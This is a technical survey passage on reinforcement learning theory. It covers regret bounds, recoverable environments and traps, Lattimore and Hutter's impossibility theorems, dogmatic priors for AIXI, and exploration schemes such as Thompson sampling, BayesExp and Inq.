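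Most of these algorithms keep a separate record for each state, which is impractical for large problems. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach*, analyse a method that instead adjusts the parameters of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network. They prove regret of order √T, ignoring logarithms, in unichain MDPs. Earlier regret guarantees for such policy-gradient methods required ergodicity. Regret is measured against the best policy that the parameters can express, so low regret does not imply good performance if the network cannot represent a good policy.

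Weaker assumptions can also slow learning, especially when the agent has to respect a constraint. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, study an agent that maximises reward while keeping the long-run average of a second score above a threshold. In weakly communicating MDPs, their algorithm keeps both the regret and the total violation of the constraint to order T^(2/3), improving on the best earlier bound for that setting, T^(3/4). They assume that the transition probabilities are linear in known features, that the agent knows how rewards and scores depend on those features, and that some policy meets the constraint with a margin of known size. The total violation counts surpluses as negative shortfalls, so good steps offset bad ones. This suits a limit on average pollution but not a ban on fatal collisions, which safe driving at other times can't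 offset. Yu and colleagues leave multichain MDPs open.

A guarantee for a whole class is also useful to a designer who wants to be prepared for the worst MDP in it. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, prove that a policy with sublinear regret in every MDP of a set also has the best possible worst-case average reward over that set. They show that such policies exist when the MDPs are weakly communicating, and construct a set without this property in which every policy has linear regret. They also warn that a policy with the best long-run average can still do arbitrarily badly early on. To limit these early losses, they propose a policy that acts optimally for the suspected worst case while testing whether the data fit it, and switches to a learning algorithm only if the test fails. This policy's total shortfall against the worst-case average stays below a constant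 of the order of the span.

All these results assume that the MDP belongs to a particular class, and an agent cannot safely check that assumption. Until the agent has tried an action in a given state, its data fit an MDP in which that action is harmless just as well as one in which it leads to a trap. Algorithms for estimating the diameter exist, but they work by exploring, so they may discover a trap by entering it. The designer therefore has to base the assumption on what they already know about the environment.

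### From the agent's own position back to the start

An assumption about recovery can also turn a guarantee that ignores past damage into one that counts it. Zamir and colleagues use this in their proof. They first add up, over all steps, the difference between the optimal discounted value of the agent's current state and the reward it receives. An agent in hell scores well on this measure, since both numbers are zero, and sublinear bounds on it need no assumption about the structure of the MDP. They then show that in a weakly communicating MDP, with values normalised to lie between 0 and 1,

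regret after T steps ≤ this sum + T × (the largest difference between the optimal values of any two states).

In Heaven or Hell the last difference would be 1, so the added term would be T and the inequality would be useless. In a weakly communicating MDP, setting the discount factor to 1 − 1/T shrinks the difference to at most 2 · span / T, so the added term is at most twice the span, however large T is. This works because the agent looks far enough ahead that the reward lost during any recovery is a small part of the total.

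### Recoverability in general environments

In a general environment the agent may never see the same situation twice, so returning to an earlier state is not a useful notion. Leike and colleagues replace it with a condition on value. Write E*[V*(h)] for the expected optimal value at step t if the agent has followed the optimal policy so far, and E^π[V*(h)] for the same quantity if it has followed some other policy π. The environment is recoverable if

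the supremum over all policies π of |E*[V*(h)] − E^π[V*(h)]| → 0 as t → ∞.

An environment is recoverable if the optimal policy can take over from the worst possible policy after t − 1 steps and, for large t, still expect almost as much value as if it had acted from the start. A bandit satisfies this trivially, because past pulls do not change the arms' rewards. Heaven or Hell does not satisfy it, because the difference in value is 1 at every step. An environment where all reward stops at step 100 whatever the agent does is still recoverable, because the condition concerns only the agent's influence and not the quality of the environment.

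Leike and colleagues prove that an agent has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment if it is asymptotically optimal in mean there and the discounting meets three conditions. The discount weights must be positive, they must never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than the time step t.

First, recoverability implies that, late enough in the run, the agent's past actions have barely reduced the reward it can still obtain, since the optimal value from its histories is on average nearly the same as from the histories of any rival policy. Second, optimality in mean implies that the agent's own value is close to that optimal value. Therefore, from every late step onwards, the agent's expected discounted reward falls short of any rival's by less than some small ε.

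The third step turns discounted reward into a plain total. If the shortfall stays below ε from step t₀ on, the regret after m steps is at most

t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) · H,

where H is the effective horizon at step m. The first term allows for losing everything before t₀, and the last allows for losses near the end of the period, which the discounted comparison does not fully capture. With ε = 0.01, t₀ = 10,000, m = 1,000,000 and a horizon of 459 steps, the bound is about 20,400, or 0.02 per step. As m grows the loss per step falls towards ε, and ε can be as small as one likes. But the theorem provides no value for t₀, so it gives no rate.

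The conditions on the discounting are needed. If some steps have no weight, or much less than their neighbours, the agent may do badly on them with little effect on its own objective. If the horizon grows in proportion to t, as it does with the weights 1/(t(t+1)), the agent can infinitely often explore for a fixed fraction of its horizon, each time losing a fixed fraction of all the reward available so far.

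Thompson sampling is optimal in mean for any countable class of environments, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable member of the class. This result covers a far wider range of environments than finite MDPs, but few environments are recoverable under ordinary discounting.

### The catch with a fixed horizon

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step, any overload breaks it, and a repair always takes exactly 100 steps. This is a communicating MDP in which every mistake can be fully repaired. Yet with a discount factor of 0.99, the optimal value just after a breakdown is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, compared with 1 for a working machine. For any t, some policy breaks the machine just before step t, so the difference in the definition never falls below 0.63 and the environment is not recoverable.

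The discounting causes this problem. Under a fixed horizon, losing 100 steps always matters equally, so recovery must keep getting faster over time to meet the definition. Leike and colleagues note that weakly communicating partially observed MDPs, in which the agent sees only signals of the underlying state, then fail the condition as well.

Their remedy is to let the horizon grow, but more slowly than time itself. They suggest giving step t the weight

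γₜ = e^(−√t) / √t.

The remaining weight Γₜ is then about 2e^(−√t), and the horizon grows roughly in proportion to √t. The machine's 100 steps of repair carry about 39% of the remaining weight at step 10,000, 5% at step 1 million and 0.5% at step 100 million. This share goes to zero, so the machine is now recoverable. Every weakly communicating partially observed MDP with finitely many states is likewise recoverable under any discounting whose horizon grows without limit.

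This fix changes the agent's objective. A designer who chose a discount factor of 0.99 because they care about the next 459 steps must instead build an agent that looks further and further ahead as time passes. Otherwise the theorem does not apply, even in an environment where mistakes are easy to undo.

### Are real mistakes reversible enough?

The real world meets none of these conditions exactly. Burnt fuel cannot be restored, for example, and dead people cannot be revived. But one can argue that the conditions hold approximately, because most actions that look reasonable have no important irreversible consequences. Most physical effects are local and soon fade into heat. As long as the sun supplies energy, people can usually repair, replace or regrow what they have lost. For the theory, it is enough that the agent can reach a situation nearly as good as the one it spoiled.

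If recoverability holds only approximately, an approximate guarantee can still hold. Suppose that the difference in the definition of recoverability eventually stays below some small η instead of going to zero. The proof by Leike and colleagues still works with a small change. The agent's past may have left it up to η worse off than the optimal policy, and a rival's past may have left the rival up to η better off, so the agent's regret per step is at most 2η in the limit. With η = 0.01, its regret over a million steps would be at most about 20,000, plus whatever it lost while learning.

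It is less clear whether the defence justifies a small η. The limit must apply to the agent's entire history, not to each mistake separately. If every mistake permanently destroys 1% of the remaining value, a hundred mistakes destroy about 63% of the original value. A certain loss of 1% also has the same expected value as a 1% chance of losing everything.

A larger difficulty is that recoverability covers all policies, including those that do as much damage as possible, while the defence of it concerns actions that look reasonable. A more modest assumption would name a baseline policy and require only that the agent could always make up for that policy's departures from the optimal course within a set number of steps. That is easier to believe of a cautious human driver than of every possible driver. But it protects only an agent that stays close to the baseline, and an agent that is asymptotically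 optimal in a rich class of environments must explore well beyond it.

One could also assume that safety can be built up in stages. A simple first policy runs for a limited time, so it seldom meets a trap, and it collects the knowledge that a more capable second policy needs to be equally safe. Later stages repeat the process. With a risk of one in a billion per step, a first stage of a million steps has a 0.1% chance of ending in a trap. Apprentices learn dangerous trades in roughly this way. As a formal assumption, though, it nearly assumes the conclusion, because any environment in which some algorithm learns safely satisfies it with that algorithm as the first policy.

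The historical evidence for the defence is mixed. Evolution has run by trial and error for billions of years without ending all life, although most species that ever lived are extinct. Governments restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer after some of the damage was apparent, and the damage was slow enough to leave them time to act. But nobody can safely learn to prevent nuclear war by trial and error.

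## Checking whether the guarantee can be attained at all

A designer who cannot assume that mistakes are reversible might give up on regret guarantees and ask only for asymptotic optimality, since traps are no obstacle to it. But a large enough class of environments presents another obstacle, because something the agent tested long ago may have changed since, and the agent can only find out by testing it again.

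Lattimore and Hutter proved three impossibility results in their Theorem 8. The environment class contains every environment that a program can compute without random numbers. The results also apply to any larger class, because a guarantee for the larger class would cover this one too. A policy here is deterministic, meaning the same history always leads to the same action.

1. If a program can compute the discount weights, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
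2. No policy that a program can compute is even weakly asymptotically optimal.
3. If step t has weight 1/(t(t+1)), so that the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal.

Parts 1 and 3 cover even policies that no program could carry out, such as AIXI.

### Part 1: a reward behind a long run of bad actions

Suppose there are two actions: "up", which gives a reward of 1/2, and "down", which gives 0. The best policy always plays up and has value 1/2. Call a run of downs long if it carries just over a quarter of the discount weight remaining when it starts. With a discount factor of 0.99, a long run is 29 steps.

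If a deterministic policy makes infinitely many long runs, then at the start of each one, more than a quarter of the remaining weight falls on steps that bring no reward, so the policy's value is below 3/8 and the gap is above 1/8. A strongly optimal policy therefore makes only finitely many long runs. Let T be a step after which it never makes another.

We now change the environment so that, after step T, completing a long run of downs unlocks a reward of 1 for every further down. The policy never completes such a run, so it receives the same rewards as before, makes the same choices and has a value of at most 1/2. An agent that plays down from any later step onwards loses at most a quarter of the weight and then receives 1 at every step, so its value is at least 3/4. The gap between the two values is at least 1/4 at every step after T.

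A program for this second environment needs only the number T and the length of a long run, which is why the discount weights have to be computable. The program does not need to simulate the policy, so the proof also works for policies that are not computable.

From this proof, Lattimore and Hutter conclude that a strongly optimal agent must stop exploring. In Leike's example, however, an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, for an entire effective horizon each time, in case something has changed. A deterministic agent cannot meet both requirements, because whenever it starts a long run of exploration it is certain to complete it, which lowers its value.

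A randomised agent can do both, at least in these environments. Suppose the agent plays down at step t with probability t^(−1/29), independently at each step, and plays down forever if it ever receives a reward of 1. Around step t, the probability that 29 consecutive steps are all downs is about 1/t. Over successive blocks of 29 steps these probabilities add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent makes a long run after T, whatever T is. But in the original environment the gap before step t is at most half of t^(−1/29), which goes to zero, because late enough the agent expects to return to up almost immediately, even in the middle of a long run. The agent is therefore strongly optimal in both environments, but it converges slowly. The probability of playing down is still 62% after a million steps and reaches 10% only at step 10²⁹.

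Leike emphasises that parts 1 and 3 hold only for deterministic policies. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a randomised agent called Inq that is strongly optimal in all computable environments under geometric discounting, even though its probability of exploring goes to zero.

Kim and Lee cite the theorem as ruling out deterministic policies for tolerances below 1/4. If the policy may keep making long runs, the proof supports only 1/8, which is the shortfall it guarantees for such a policy in the original environment. Defining a long run as a third of the weight instead of a quarter raises the guaranteed shortfall to 1/6 in one environment or the other.

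### Part 2: an environment that punishes the policy

The proof of part 2 is much shorter. Given a program for the policy, we can build an environment that runs this program on the history so far and gives a reward of 0 for the action the program chooses and 1 for any other action. The policy always earns 0 in this environment, where another policy would earn 1 at every step. The gap is 1 at every step under any discounting, and so is its running average. This argument doesn't apply to AIXI because no program can compute its actions, so no program can compute the environment that would always give it 0.

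Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program that uses random numbers could do better, though they thought it unlikely. A small change to the environment rules out these programs too. The environment can calculate the probability of each of the agent's two actions, to any accuracy, and give a reward of 1 for the less likely action and 0 for the other. The agent's expected reward is then at most about 1/2 per step, although a reward of 1 is available. Randomness therefore overcomes the obstacle in part 1 but not the one in part 2. Programs can only approximate any agent, including Inq, that has a limit guarantee for all computable environments.

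Lattimore and Hutter argue that this matters less than it seems, because the punishing environment is about as complex as the policy and has to be hostile to that particular policy, which the world generally is not. They make an exception for environments that contain other learning agents, where each side might need to become ever more complex to outwit the other. A designer can also settle for a smaller class of environments. If a program can list and run every environment in the class, a program with random numbers can be weakly optimal in that class under geometric discounting. Such a class necessarily leaves out the environment that punishes this program. One example is the class of finite MDPs with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

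### Part 3: when a test takes half a lifetime

With a fixed horizon, weak optimality allows exploration because a run of 29 steps is a negligible part of a long lifetime. Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal policy for geometric discounting. With weights of 1/(t(t+1)), however, half of the weight remaining at step t lies beyond step 2t, so a test that covers the other half must last t steps, as long as the agent has already been running.

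Suppose up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 1/4, and a policy infinitely often plays down from some step t to step 2t. During the first half of each such run, at least a quarter of the remaining weight falls within the run, so the policy's value is at least 1/16 below the optimal value. By the end of the run, these steps are a quarter of all steps so far, so the running average of the gap is at least 1/64. Since this happens infinitely often, the average does not go to zero.

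A weakly optimal policy therefore makes only finitely many of these doubling runs. As in part 1, we can build a second environment in which a doubling run after the policy's last one unlocks a reward of 1 for every further down. From a late step, always playing down earns 1/4 over half of the weight and 1 over the other half, for a value of 5/8, while the policy gets at most 1/2. The gap is at least 1/8 at every late step, so the average gap is also at least 1/8 in the limit.

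The proof covers one set of weights, but Leike reports a later theorem by Lattimore that extends the result to every discounting scheme whose horizon does not grow more slowly than time. Lattimore and Hutter also considered undiscounted rewards in environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, where the agent can maximise the sum. All three impossibility results still hold there, and Lattimore and Hutter's own weakly optimal policy no longer works.

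An agent could again defeat the construction by randomising. At each step 2ⁿ it starts a run of downs, and after every step it abandons the run with probability ln(n)/2ⁿ. The chance that the run lasts until step 2ⁿ⁺¹ is about 1/n, and these chances add up to infinity, so the agent completes infinitely many doubling runs. But at every moment the run's expected remaining length is 2ⁿ/ln(n). As a fraction of 2ⁿ this goes to zero, and so does the gap. This strategy works for one family of environments and does not provide an agent for all of them. For the whole class, Thompson sampling is at least optimal in mean, however the horizon grows.

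### Why a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal in all computable environments. Orseau refuted the conjecture in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) for any prior fixed in advance, including AIXI's. Leike proves a sharper version of this result, which Orseau published in 2013.

In one environment, staying put gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, while exploring at step t starts a stretch without reward that carries all but a fraction 1/t of the weight on future rewards. Exploring at step 1,000 is therefore worth at most 0.001. A Bayes-optimal agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, so if the agent explored infinitely often, it would have to expect almost no reward whenever it explored late in its life.

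But the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses, with some prior weight w. Because this environment is deterministic, it predicts every observation correctly and its weight never drops below w. Staying put forever therefore always has an expected value of at least w/2, so an agent that maximises expected value never chooses a plan that it values below this, which is 0.005 if w = 0.01. Once its estimates are accurate enough, this rules out exploring, so the agent explores only finitely often.

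Now take another environment that is identical up to and including the agent's last exploratory action, but gives a reward of 1 for every exploratory action after that. The agent takes no more of these actions, so it never observes the difference. Its gap is 1/2 at every later step, so it is not asymptotically optimal in the strong sense, the weak sense or in mean. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

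Cohen and colleagues give a numerical example with far fewer hypotheses. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives either 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or 0 forever. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to "forever" and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each step i = 0, 1, 2, and so on. The discount factor is 0.9.

An agent that never tries action 1 has a value of 0.5. Suppose instead that the agent tries it once, at step 0. With probability 1/4 it finds a reward of 1 and keeps it forever. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and then earns 1/2 forever, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is

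0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

so the agent should explore at some point early on.

Suppose that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This refutes every hypothesis with i ≤ 100 and raises the probability of "never" to 102/103. If the agent tries again at any later step, the expected value is at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than the 0.5 it gets from action 0. Waiting does not change this comparison, because action 0 gives the same reward under every hypothesis and the probabilities stay where they are. If action 1 starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent will earn half of what it could for the rest of time.

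A failure before step 100 can also end exploration. After a failure at step k, the probability that action 1 will ever pay is 1/(k+3). Another try can be worthwhile only if this probability exceeds 1/11, so a single failure at step 8 or later ends exploration permanently. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is step 98. A more patient agent explores for longer, but it still eventually stops under any fixed discount factor.

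### The dogmatic prior

The agent in that example at least tests the alternative first. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a prior can prevent even a first test. For any computable policy π and any threshold ε, they construct a "dogmatic prior" under which AIXI follows π as long as π's expected value, calculated under an ordinary prior, stays above ε.

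Let ξ be the mixture of all computable environments under the ordinary prior. A second, punishing environment behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. The new prior gives weight 1/2 to the punishing environment and ε/2 to ξ. As long as the agent follows π, both make the same predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their weights. Normalized, these weights stay at 1/(1+ε) for the punishing environment and ε/(1+ε) for ξ. Deviating brings reward only if ξ is the true environment, so its expected value is at most ε/(1+ε). This is less than the value of following π, which is greater than ε by assumption.

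With ε = 0.01, the agent will keep following a policy that earns 0.02 per step rather than try anything else. In a bandit it can stay forever on any arm that yields more than the threshold, and in an MDP it can keep repeating any loop that does. Leike and Hutter also consider predicting a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. If π gets only every third bit right, AIXI will do the same and score lower than an agent that tosses a coin. An agent that maximizes only the next reward avoids this problem, because the threat of future punishment doesn't affect its choices.

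The dogmatic prior still gives positive weight to every computable environment, including the true one. This condition, called a grain of truth, guarantees that Bayesian predictions converge to the true probabilities (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*). Here, the predictions converge only for the actions the agent takes.

A preference for simplicity is not a dependable safeguard, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter calculate how much a language has to favour the dogma, and for ε = 0.01 such a language can still run any program from an ordinary language with at most seven extra bits. Changing the language alters the bound on total errors by a constant for an agent that only predicts a computable sequence, but for AIXI it can determine what the agent does for the rest of its life.

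The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible also depends on the prior. The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence is the same prior-weighted average reward that AIXI maximises, so AIXI scores highest if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a different prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores almost as high as AIXI under some prior.

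Pareto optimality, which Hutter also proved for AIXI, is trivial in this class because every policy has it. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that rewards them differently from the point where their actions first differ. It gives 1 forever after the original policy's action and 0 forever after the rival's.

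### Where Bayes-optimal agents do succeed

Hutter proved in 2002 that a Bayes-optimal agent over a countable class of environments, such as AIXI, is self-optimising in that class if any policy is. The precise result concerns the histories that a given policy produces in the true environment μ. If there is a policy whose gap would go to zero on these histories whichever environment in the class were the true one, then the Bayes-optimal agent's gap in μ also goes to zero on them.

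The proof compares averages over the class, weighted by the agent's current beliefs. By definition, no policy has a higher average value than the Bayes-optimal one, so no policy has a smaller average gap. Therefore

(weight of μ) × (Bayes-optimal agent's gap in μ) ≤ its average gap ≤ the rival's average gap → 0.

With probability 1, the weight of μ does not go to zero, so the Bayes-optimal agent's gap in μ must go to zero. For example, if μ has weight 0.1 and the rival's average gap is 0.001, the agent's gap in μ is at most 0.001/0.1 = 0.01.

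Hutter's theorem is consistent with Orseau's result, but it is easy to misread. Leike calls it "a source of great confusion" because Hutter's original statement was not explicit about which policy generates the histories. Most asymptotically optimal policies are guaranteed to do well only on their own histories, which contain the exploration they need. Applied to such a policy, the theorem implies that a Bayes-optimal agent would act well if it were given that policy's history. To conclude that the agent succeeds on its own, we need another policy that can take over from the agent's history, which may lack the necessary exploration, and still do nearly as well as possible in every environment of the class. No such policy exists for the class of all computable environments.

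Leike explains that an agent cannot combine the two by exploring thoroughly first and then switching to the Bayes-optimal policy. The right time to switch depends on how close the agent is to optimal in the true environment, and the agent does not know which environment that is.

A suitable rival does exist for finite communicating MDPs (which Leike calls ergodic), provided that the horizon grows without limit. The rival ignores the history, explores everything again and then exploits what it has found. For a given MDP and level of confidence, the exploration takes a fixed number of steps on average, so its share of the horizon shrinks as the horizon grows. The Bayes-optimal agent is therefore strongly optimal in this class, whatever its prior. The result fails with a bounded horizon, because a dogmatic prior can again keep the agent from ever exploring.

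Kim and Lee's agent has the opposite strengths. It gets within a chosen tolerance of the optimum on its own histories, but it is not self-optimising. If it learns from data that another policy generated, it tends to choose the actions that would be best if that policy, which might act badly, chose all the later actions. AIXI avoids this problem because it plans its own future actions.

### How defenders of Bayes-optimality reply

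The main defence is that asymptotic optimality is the wrong standard. It requires success in every environment of the class, however improbable, while a Bayes-optimal agent weighs each environment by its probability. In the example by Cohen and colleagues, testing action 1 again after the failure at step 100 lowers value by about 0.05 if the action never gives a reward. The possible gain is 0.5, with a probability of at most 1/103, so the expected loss is about ten times the expected gain. *From AGI to ASI* observes that an agent can explore too much as well as too little. Cohen and colleagues themselves say that giving up exploration "seems like reasonable behavior", given the dangers they find in exploring everything.

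The argument is sound if the prior is. Defenders can say that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior, since it singles out one policy and assigns high probability to bad outcomes under any other. Leike and Hutter agree that the programming languages behind their examples are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One attempt searched for a stable distribution over languages based on how easily they can simulate each other, but no such distribution exists. Requiring that the language be easy to translate to and from some reference language only moves the problem to the choice of the reference.

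A more practical reply is to keep the Bayesian beliefs but make the agent explore more than its own calculations justify. Lattimore and Hutter expected this to make AIXI weakly optimal. But the resulting agent is no longer Bayes-optimal, which is the property the defence was meant to protect.

The online discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* argues against simply preferring Bayes-optimality, on the grounds that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior, so the label reveals little about how much an agent will explore or learn. A Bayes-optimal agent may balance learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one does, but nothing ensures that the balance is right. An engineer needs to examine a Bayes-optimal agent's prior before drawing any conclusion about how the agent will behave.

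## Choosing an exploration rule for an unknown environment

A Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring too early to be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, so a designer who wants that guarantee has to make the agent explore more. In a bandit, picking a random arm with probability 1/t at step t is enough, but in a general environment this rule can fail even though the agent never stops exploring.

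### Why random exploration is not enough

Suppose an agent can either wait, for a reward of 1/2, or pull a lever, for a reward of 0. Pulling the lever at step 1,024, or at any later step whose number is a power of two, unlocks a reward of 1 at every step after that. Pulling it at any other step unlocks nothing. At step t, the agent pulls the lever with probability 1/t and otherwise waits, since waiting has given more reward so far.

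The agent pulls the lever infinitely often, but the expected number of pulls at the steps that matter is only 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 + … = 1/512, so in at least 511 runs out of 512 it never finds the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a pull at one of these steps is worth 0.99 and waiting is worth about 0.5. This gap of about 0.49 recurs at infinitely many steps, so the agent is neither strongly optimal nor optimal in mean. It is still weakly optimal because these steps are so rare. It would not even be weakly optimal if the lever instead displayed a long password that unlocks the reward whenever the agent enters it. The optimal policy already includes the password, so the agent would then fall short of it at every step.

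Cohen and colleagues say that simple random exploration fails because of exponentially rare events like these. Exploring more often doesn't solve the problem, because the events can be rarer still. The randomised agent in the previous section, which explored with probability t^(−1/29), would make only about 41 pulls at time steps that are powers of two in its entire life. For any computable exploration probability that falls to zero, there is an environment in which the first informative step comes when that probability is below 1/2, the second when it is below 1/4, the third when it is below 1/8, and so on.

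Optimism of the kind UCRL2 uses doesn't help either, because it relies on repeated visits to the same states.

That leaves two approaches. An agent can use its hypotheses to plan experiments, so that it pulls the lever at the right moment, as Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq do. Or it can explore at a constant rate forever and accept a small permanent loss, as AIQI does.

### Thompson sampling

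Thompson sampling was proposed in 1933 for bandit problems. An agent using it updates its beliefs as a Bayes-optimal agent does, but acts on one hypothesis at a time. Leike and colleagues use the following version for general environments.

1. The designer chooses tolerances ε₁, ε₂, ε₃, … that fall to zero.
2. At step t, the agent draws one environment at random, each with probability equal to its current weight.
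3. It follows the policy that is optimal in that environment for one effective horizon with tolerance εₜ.
4. It updates the weights and draws again.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent follows one hypothesis for 459 steps when the tolerance is 0.01 and for 688 steps when it is 0.001. It commits for this long because some experiments take a whole horizon. In the lever example, an agent that draws a "working lever" environment shortly before step 4,096 waits until that step and then pulls the lever.

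Leike explains why this works by sorting the hypotheses into three groups. Some have an optimal policy that also does well in the true environment, so drawing them does no harm. Others predict more reward than the true environment can give. When the agent draws one of these, it gets less reward than predicted, and the hypothesis loses weight. The rest predict too little reward. The agent may learn nothing from acting on one of them, because the true environment may behave exactly as the hypothesis predicts under that policy. But the true environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent continues to draw good hypotheses, and the rewards it then gets refute the pessimistic ones.

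This argument is easiest to make precise in environments without randomness. Otherwise bad luck can look like a false hypothesis, and Leike and colleagues use a different proof. A Bayesian agent's forecasts about its own policy converge to the truth, so the hypotheses that keep an appreciable weight must eventually agree closely about the results of that policy. If none of their weights ever falls below w, the agent has a chance of at least w² of following any particular one of their optimal policies for two draws in a row. The hypotheses must therefore also agree closely about each of those policies, or the disagreement would show up in the forecasts. Let μ be the true environment, ρ the one the agent draws, and 3β the largest remaining disagreement about value. Then, with high probability,

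best value in μ < (value in ρ of μ's best policy) + 3β ≤ (best value in ρ) + 3β < (value in μ of ρ's best policy) + 6β.

So the agent's policy falls short by less than 6β, and β can be arbitrarily small if t is large enough. This proves optimality in mean.

The agent is not strongly optimal, because it carries through the experiments it starts. In Leike and colleagues' counterexample, staying put gives a reward of 1/2, and two consecutive exploratory actions may lead to a reward of 1. The first action gives no reward, and neither does the second if the reward of 1 isn't there. Infinitely often, the agent draws a hypothesis in which it is there. In the true environment, the best choice after the first action is to turn back, but the agent always takes the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, this puts the agent's value at least 0.00495 below the optimal value each time. Leike and colleagues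 expect that drawing a new hypothesis at every step could give strong optimality, under strong assumptions about the discounting.

Leike and colleagues explicitly leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, but later papers state that it is. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes both Thompson sampling and BayesExp as weakly optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) does the same, citing Leike and colleagues for the proof, and Cohen and colleagues repeat the claim in 2020. The cited theorem is about optimality in mean, which doesn't imply weak optimality, as the example of the agent that errs in random blocks showed. A designer who needs weak optimality should therefore not rely on these papers' claims about Thompson sampling.

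Thompson sampling can also lose a lot of reward searching for a small improvement. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit in which arm 1 is almost always good enough. Suppose arm 1 pays 0.995, one of 100 other arms pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent stays on arm 1 and loses 0.005 per step. Thompson sampling tries about 50 wrong arms on average before it finds the best one. In the version above, it stays on each wrong arm for at least 459 steps, so it loses about 23,000 units of reward, which the Bayes-optimal agent would take more than four million steps to lose.

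### BayesExp

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, explores when it expects to learn enough. It measures learning by information gain, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's old and new beliefs:

information gain = the sum over all environments of (new weight) × log₂(new weight / old weight).

In the bandit where arm B gives a reward with probability 0.8 under one hypothesis and 0.2 under the other, one pull of arm B gives the agent about 0.28 bits of information if both hypotheses start with weight 1/2. Whatever the result, one weight rises to 0.8 and the other falls to 0.2. Pulling arm A, whose reward the agent knows, gives it no information.

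Unpredictability would be a worse measure. A flip of a coin the agent knows to be fair is as unpredictable as a flip can be, but seeing the result changes none of its beliefs. Leike notes that agents seeking unpredictable observations get distracted by noise.

The agent works as follows.

1. The designer chooses thresholds ε₁, ε₂, ε₃, … that fall to zero.
2. At step t, the agent calculates the highest expected information gain that any policy could achieve over the next effective horizon, again with tolerance εₜ.
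3. If this gain exceeds εₜ, the agent follows the most informative policy for the whole horizon.
4. Otherwise, it takes one Bayes-optimal action. It then returns to step 2.

Aslanides describes this as tracking two value functions, one for reward and one for information. When the agent isn't exploring, it expects to learn little from any course of action within its horizon, so its remaining hypotheses make nearly the same predictions about all of them. Its Bayes-optimal action is then nearly optimal in the true environment.

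For weak optimality, the fraction of steps spent exploring must also tend to zero. This holds if the horizon never shrinks and the ratio of horizon to threshold, Hₜ(εₜ)/εₜ, grows more slowly than t. For example, if the agent has 20 bits to learn and the threshold is 0.01 bits, it can start at most 2,000 bursts of exploration, on average over its prior, before it has nothing left to learn. At 459 steps each, these bursts take up to 918,000 steps, which is a small share of a run only if the run lasts many millions of steps. The thresholds must therefore fall slowly. A suitable sequence of thresholds always exists if the horizon grows more slowly than time.

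BayesExp makes no random choices, so by the impossibility theorem for deterministic policies it cannot be strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments. Each exploration burst also lasts a full horizon, during which the agent neglects reward.

### Inq

Until 2019, nobody knew whether any policy could be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues then showed that the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq) is. They had in mind environments where the agent keeps entering entirely new situations, as a chatbot does in its conversations.

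Inq considers exploratory plans, called "expeditions", of every length m. For each m, it finds the expedition with the highest expected information gain starting now, and recalls the best one it could have started at each of the previous m − 1 steps. At every step, it does the following:

1. It gives the next action of each expedition the probability

   min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η × the information gain expected at the expedition's start },

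   where η is a constant that the designer chooses.
2. It draws at random whether to take one of these actions, and if so which.
3. If it draws none, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

The limit 1/(m²(m+1)) keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. Expeditions of length m have m possible starting points, so their probabilities add up to at most 1/(m(m+1)), and the sum of 1/(m(m+1)) over all m is exactly 1.

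Unlike BayesExp, Inq never commits to finishing an expedition. To continue one, it has to draw the same expedition again at every step, so it is always likely to return to exploiting soon. This keeps its value high even in the middle of an expedition. The expeditions it can draw include ones that started at earlier steps, because otherwise it could never complete one. Completing a long expedition is still extremely unlikely. For m = 10, the probability of drawing a given expedition is at most 1/1,100 per step, so the chance of drawing all ten of its actions is at most about 4 in 10³¹. The agent can also complete the expedition if other draws happen to select the same actions, but the proof doesn't rely on this.

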